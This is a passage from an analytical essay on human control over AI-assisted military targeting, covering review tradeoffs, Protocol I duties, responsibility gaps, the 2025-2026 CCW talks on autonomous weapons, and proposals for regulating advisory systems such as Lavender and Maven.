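| Total errors | 50 | 29 | 64 |

The check removes 21 errors in one case and adds 14 in the other, even though the reviewer rejects the same number of real targets in both.

The totals count the two kinds of error equally, though they are rarely equally bad. With the same evidence, the reviewer gives up 19 real targets to prevent five wrong attacks, which is worthwhile only if a wrong attack is at least about four times as bad as a missed target. It may well be if the real targets are warehouses and the wrong attacks would hit homes, but perhaps not if each missed target is a missile about to hit a barracks. The veto protects against a rare disaster only if the reviewer can recognise it.

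The table also leaves out how long a check takes. If a check takes a minute and a missile arrives in 30 seconds, waiting for approval has the same effect as rejecting all 950 real targets. This is the strongest argument for the directive's exemption for supervised defences, but it does not apply to attacks on buildings.

Anthropic's argument about reliability could also stop applying as models improve. Amodei was writing about the Claude models of early 2026, and a later model might perform well in realistic tests against people trying to fool it. His other reason for limits doesn't depend on accuracy. In an essay that January, he called for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Accurate weapons would be more useful to a government that wanted to attack its own citizens, but soldiers who must approve each attack can refuse.

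### What a ban on unsupervised weapons leaves out

A limit on autonomous weapons still permits strikes that people approve only as a formality. Anthropic's terms did not prevent Claude from summarising intelligence in Maven, because people approved the strikes. The 20-second human checks reported for Lavender would also have satisfied this limit.

The directive could encourage token human approval. A developer who wants to avoid the senior review can add a button for an operator to accept each target the machine suggests. If the operator formally keeps control over which targets to attack, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and does not need the review. It must still allow "appropriate" human judgment, but the three senior officials would not check whether it does.

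This is a reason to hold advisory software to standards similar to those for autonomous weapons, as the House committee's defence bill would. It is not a reason to drop limits on autonomous weapons, because a person who has to press a button can at least refuse. Under the bill, Maven's displays, training and testing would have to meet the directive's requirements. Reviewers of autonomous weapons already have to verify under the directive that controls and training "have been demonstrated" to allow human judgment. Tests with planted false targets could demonstrate this for an advisory system.

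## The laws of war and the UN talks on human control

The laws of war apply to every party to an armed conflict, whereas Anthropic's limits applied only to customers who had signed its contract, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but lawyers generally treat its core rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds all three countries anyway. The protocol doesn't mention software, but it places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. When a machine advises those people, they need to know certain things to carry out their duties.

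### Four duties

| Duty | Articles of Protocol I | What it requires | What an attacker using machine advice must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Attack only military objectives, fighters and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting | Which facts make this person or place a lawful target now |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | How many civilians may be present, and how uncertain the estimate is |
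| Precautions | 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that proves unlawful | How old the data are, what the software did not check and how to stop the attack |
| Weapons review | 36 | Find out whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances | How the system performed in realistic tests, where it fails and what updates have changed |

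Under Article 52, a building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so an old database label can't establish that a building is one. A score like Lavender's doesn't establish that a person is a lawful target either, because the law depends on what that person is or does, not on a resemblance to known militants. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, or whether the enemy is using a school or a house for military purposes, the protocol requires attackers to presume civilian status, but it doesn't set a percentage threshold for doubt.

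Proportionality requires more than a single casualty figure. Suppose software finds a 60% chance that a building is empty and a 40% chance that ten people are asleep inside. The most likely number of deaths is zero, but the average is four. A commander who sees only the most likely number would approve the strike as if nobody could die. Even with a perfect estimate, somebody must decide whether four deaths are excessive relative to the military advantage, such as stopping rocket repairs for a month. A program can make that comparison only by using a person's choice of how to weigh deaths against military advantage.

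The duty of precaution requires "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army can't excuse missing checks by pointing to time pressure that its own choice of method created. It cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype that its promoters said could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The argument is weaker when an enemy launcher is about to fire, because the enemy then sets the pace and only a much shorter check may be feasible.

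### The reasonable commander

In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo. To judge whether an attack was proportionate, the court asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected. This test, which lawyers call the "reasonable commander" test, judges a decision by what the commander knew or should have found out at the time, so a strike that kills civilians by mistake isn't necessarily unlawful.

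Commanders have always relied on reports they couldn't check in person, so relying on software isn't unreasonable in itself. Suppose two commanders receive the same wrong recommendation with the same score of 87%. One has seen test results from similar towns, knows that the system ignores property records and has asked an analyst to look at a recent image. The other knows only that the system is usually right. If both strikes kill civilians, the first commander has a good defence. The second has a weaker one, having never found out what the score meant when it would have been easy to ask.

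Because the test depends on what reasonable commanders do, common practice can change it. Human Rights Watch warns that civilian protection may weaken as states come to accept statistical outputs in place of legal judgement. Common practice could also raise the standard. If software can compare old and new images of a building in seconds, a commander who doesn't use it may have failed to do everything feasible. The same commander could then be required to use AI to check a target and still be at fault for accepting an AI's choice of target unchecked.

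### What would make control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons review, brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group wanted operators to know about the target area, the aims of the mission and why the system had suggested a particular object. It also wanted a person to take a positive action to start each attack and to be accountable for the result.

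Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a looser standard than Article 36's in 2015. They asked for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, a properly tested weapon and trained operators. A crew that switches on an automatic gun against incoming shells could meet this standard even though nobody approves each shot, but it would fail Article 36's. An officer who approves a name after checking only that it belongs to a man would fail both, because he has too little information. The US standard sets no such minimum.

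The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for human control in a 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The first, *tracking*, requires the system, including the people who work in it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and knows, or should know, that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

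Both can be applied to the hypothetical workshop from the opening section. Suppose the commander approves the strike, and the bomb destroys the repair bays and kills three bus mechanics asleep upstairs. The commander had two main reasons to weigh, stopping the repairs and sparing civilians.

Staff can test tracking the way they test a model's stated reasons, by changing one fact and running the system again. The score would fall if the military lorries stopped coming, so the software tracks the first reason. A bus company moving in would not change the score, because leases are not among the software's inputs. The system therefore fails to track the second reason unless an analyst who reads the leases can change the result.

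Tracing fails as well. The developers know the model does badly in towns, but nobody told them about this town. The commander expects to answer for the strike but doesn't know what 87% means, and the officer on shift had two minutes and no training on how the system fails. Each has only part of the necessary understanding. The army could fix this by training the commander, or by giving someone who understands the system the power to refuse a target.

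On this account, a person can press a button for every strike and still lack meaningful control. A drone that attacks without a radio link could be under meaningful control if it searches only an empty stretch of sea for warships and its commander knows its limits. That is an advantage over the loop labels. But tracking is a matter of degree, and the two philosophers don't say how much is enough. It also matters whose reasons count. A system could faithfully follow a commander's policy of accepting 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. The account rules this out only if "relevant" reasons include moral or legal limits that the commander can't waive.

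### Who answers for a mistake

Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody might be fairly to blame for what an autonomous weapon does. If it kills prisoners, the programmers can reply that they disclosed the risk and designed the machine to make its own choices. The commander couldn't predict those choices, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for each death, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Later writers call this the "responsibility gap".

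One reply to Sparrow is that the commander chose to use an unpredictable weapon. Someone who releases a weapon into a town without knowing what it will attack is reckless, and the weapon's unpredictability makes the recklessness worse. This reply covers many of Sparrow's cases, but not those in which the army tested the weapon well, the commander took care and the machine still failed in a way nobody foresaw.

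When software only advises, a person can always be blamed, though perhaps the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator nearest to an accident a "moral crumple zone". She argues that the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The Patriot director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 fits this description.

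Under command responsibility, set out in Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, superiors are liable if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that subordinates were committing crimes, and did nothing. The rule works well against a general who ignores reports of murder, but badly when software is involved. Software can't commit a crime, and an honest operator whom it misled may not have committed one either, so there may be no crime for the superior to prevent. Superiors can still be responsible for their own decisions, such as approving a system without tests or cutting a check to 20 seconds.

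A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91, it is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. But victims can rarely sue a foreign army in practice, and a reasonable mistake may not be a violation.

Rebecca Crootof's proposal is meant for those cases. In work that began with *War Torts* (2016), she borrows from the civil law of accidents, under which a company may owe damages without having committed a crime. States would pay for certain harms to civilians in war, and the victims would not have to prove that anyone acted wilfully. This would give armies a financial reason to prevent accidents that no court would punish. But a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense, so the scheme works better as an addition to criminal law than as a replacement. States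 would also have to agree to the scheme, which is a larger obstacle.

### Three years of drafting in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

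The December 2025 version of the Dutch chair's running draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" and that, to provide it, states should have a person assess the legal obligations; limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks; stop the system from significantly changing its own mission; and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it disables itself. The draft did not require a person to approve each attack.

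The draft had one line on automation bias, a request that states "prevent and mitigate" it "as much as possible". It didn't name a method or a way to measure success, so a one-hour lecture might have met the requirement. A separate passage was more useful, calling for understandable interfaces and for training in what the system can't do. The line on bias was also oddly placed, because no one reviews an autonomous weapon's recommendations once it is searching by itself. At that point the bias can affect only the person who activates or supervises the weapon. The wording would have been more useful in rules for advisory software, which the draft didn't cover.

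In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement from 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Before the last session, in August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states not to weaken or narrow the definition of an autonomous weapon.

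The group adopted its report on 4 September after about 15 hours of final closed-door talks, which The Washington Post reconstructed from documents and the accounts of three people familiar with them. According to InternetUA's summary of the Post's article, the US and Russia each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and proposed changes faster than smaller delegations could follow. The text lost its references to ethical considerations and its demand that systems work in a "predictable and reliable" way, as Yu (2026) also reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the two countries also forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI.

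The last deleted clause may have been hard to keep, although its removal sounds the most damaging. If it meant a review of every target before every attack, it would have come close to banning autonomous weapons, including defences against missiles that arrive in seconds. A narrower clause could have exempted such defences. Losing "predictable and reliable" is harder to justify, since a commander who can't predict how a weapon will behave can't carry out the duties in Protocol I. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless describes the remaining text as a sufficient basis for a treaty.

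### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties met again in November for a review conference, which could have ordered treaty negotiations. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

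Russia's claim is partly right. The protocol's rules on distinction and proportionality apply to any weapon, and the expert group's draft repeats many of them. But existing law doesn't specify how long an autonomous weapon may search, how large an area it may cover or how well its user must understand it. Supporters of a treaty want to settle such questions in advance rather than leave them to each army. A treaty would be hard to enforce, however. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell from a drone's hardware whether its software lets it attack without its pilot.

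*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the wording through the last days of the talks. Løvold favours a treaty, but this account of the result matches JURIST's.

| Time | Proposed task for 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" appear as alternatives |
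| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly told delegates that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The parties then gave the expert group two more years and put off the decision on whether its text will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The group will at least draft an instrument, whereas its last mandate covered only elements of one. But in 2028 any party can still block a binding text, as Russia and the United States did this time.

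Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, a group of states wrote their own treaty in 1997, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. In August, the UN and the ICRC still described the CCW conference as "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. A treaty without the largest military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons, though it might discourage their suppliers and allies. Two more years of CCW talks keep those powers negotiating, but there is no sign yet that they will agree to anything binding.

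### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China has supported a ban in principle, but in 2022 it defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Among other features, they would have to be impossible to stop once launched and able to learn beyond what people expect.

China and the United States have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement covers the final decision but not the warning software that may inform it. If that software falsely detected incoming missiles, a president who believed the warning could order a launch while still having full control over the decision.

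The two governments went further in November 2026, at least in speech. After presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, a weak requirement that even a token approval would satisfy. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

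### Rules for software that only advises

The UN talks concern systems that can attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", in the words of the September report. A platform that sends proposals to an officer for approval seems to fall outside that definition. So Lavender and Maven, the systems with the best-documented effect on who gets attacked, have been largely absent from the main negotiations.

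The new definition may not exclude them as clearly as it appears to. Earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components. The adopted report covers any combination "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the law professor Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that may help a missile battery, although the battery can fire without it. Under the older wording, the station was not part of the weapon. Under the new wording, sensors and analytical software might count as part of a weapon just because they could support an autonomous attack, and states might have to review them under Article 36. The chair said that the two phrases mean the same thing, and Sari doubts that states intended the wider result. If they did, a program such as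 Maven could need a legal review as soon as someone connected it to a weapon that can fire by itself, even if officers still approved every strike.

Blanchard and Bruun set out three choices for governments: add advisory systems to the existing CCW talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or make no special arrangement. They think the evidence could justify any of the three and recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed. After November, the case for adding advisory systems to the CCW talks looks weak. States at those talks couldn't agree on the verb "negotiate", and a second subject would give opponents more to object to. A separate process could start with less divisive matters, such as how to test reviewers or record which targets software proposed.

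In a June briefing, Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The ban would last until states ensure, among other things, that systems are predictable and explainable, don't rely on unsuitable data, and work at a speed and scale their users can mentally cope with. If "basis" is read broadly, the ban would cover a program that draws a box around a lorry as well as one that scores two million people. It might also discourage the use of software that finds schools near a target. On a narrower reading, AI would not be the "basis" of a decision if a person had enough evidence from other sources. The moratorium would then work much like the bill in Congress that requires a source other than AI, and armies would be more likely to accept it.

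A third approach keeps the idea of human control but applies it to the whole targeting cycle, not only the moment of attack. Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that control in modern armies is already spread across the many people who choose aims, develop targets and plan strikes, and that a pilot who drops a bomb on given coordinates may have little of it. Under an extended standard, an army would have to show who controlled the scoring threshold, who kept the database current and who checked the results afterwards. That requirement would cover the decisions that most shaped Lavender's list and the record that put the Minab school on another target list. It could also divide responsibility among so many people that none has enough to refuse a target, unless the army names one person for each task and gives that person the power to stop the process.
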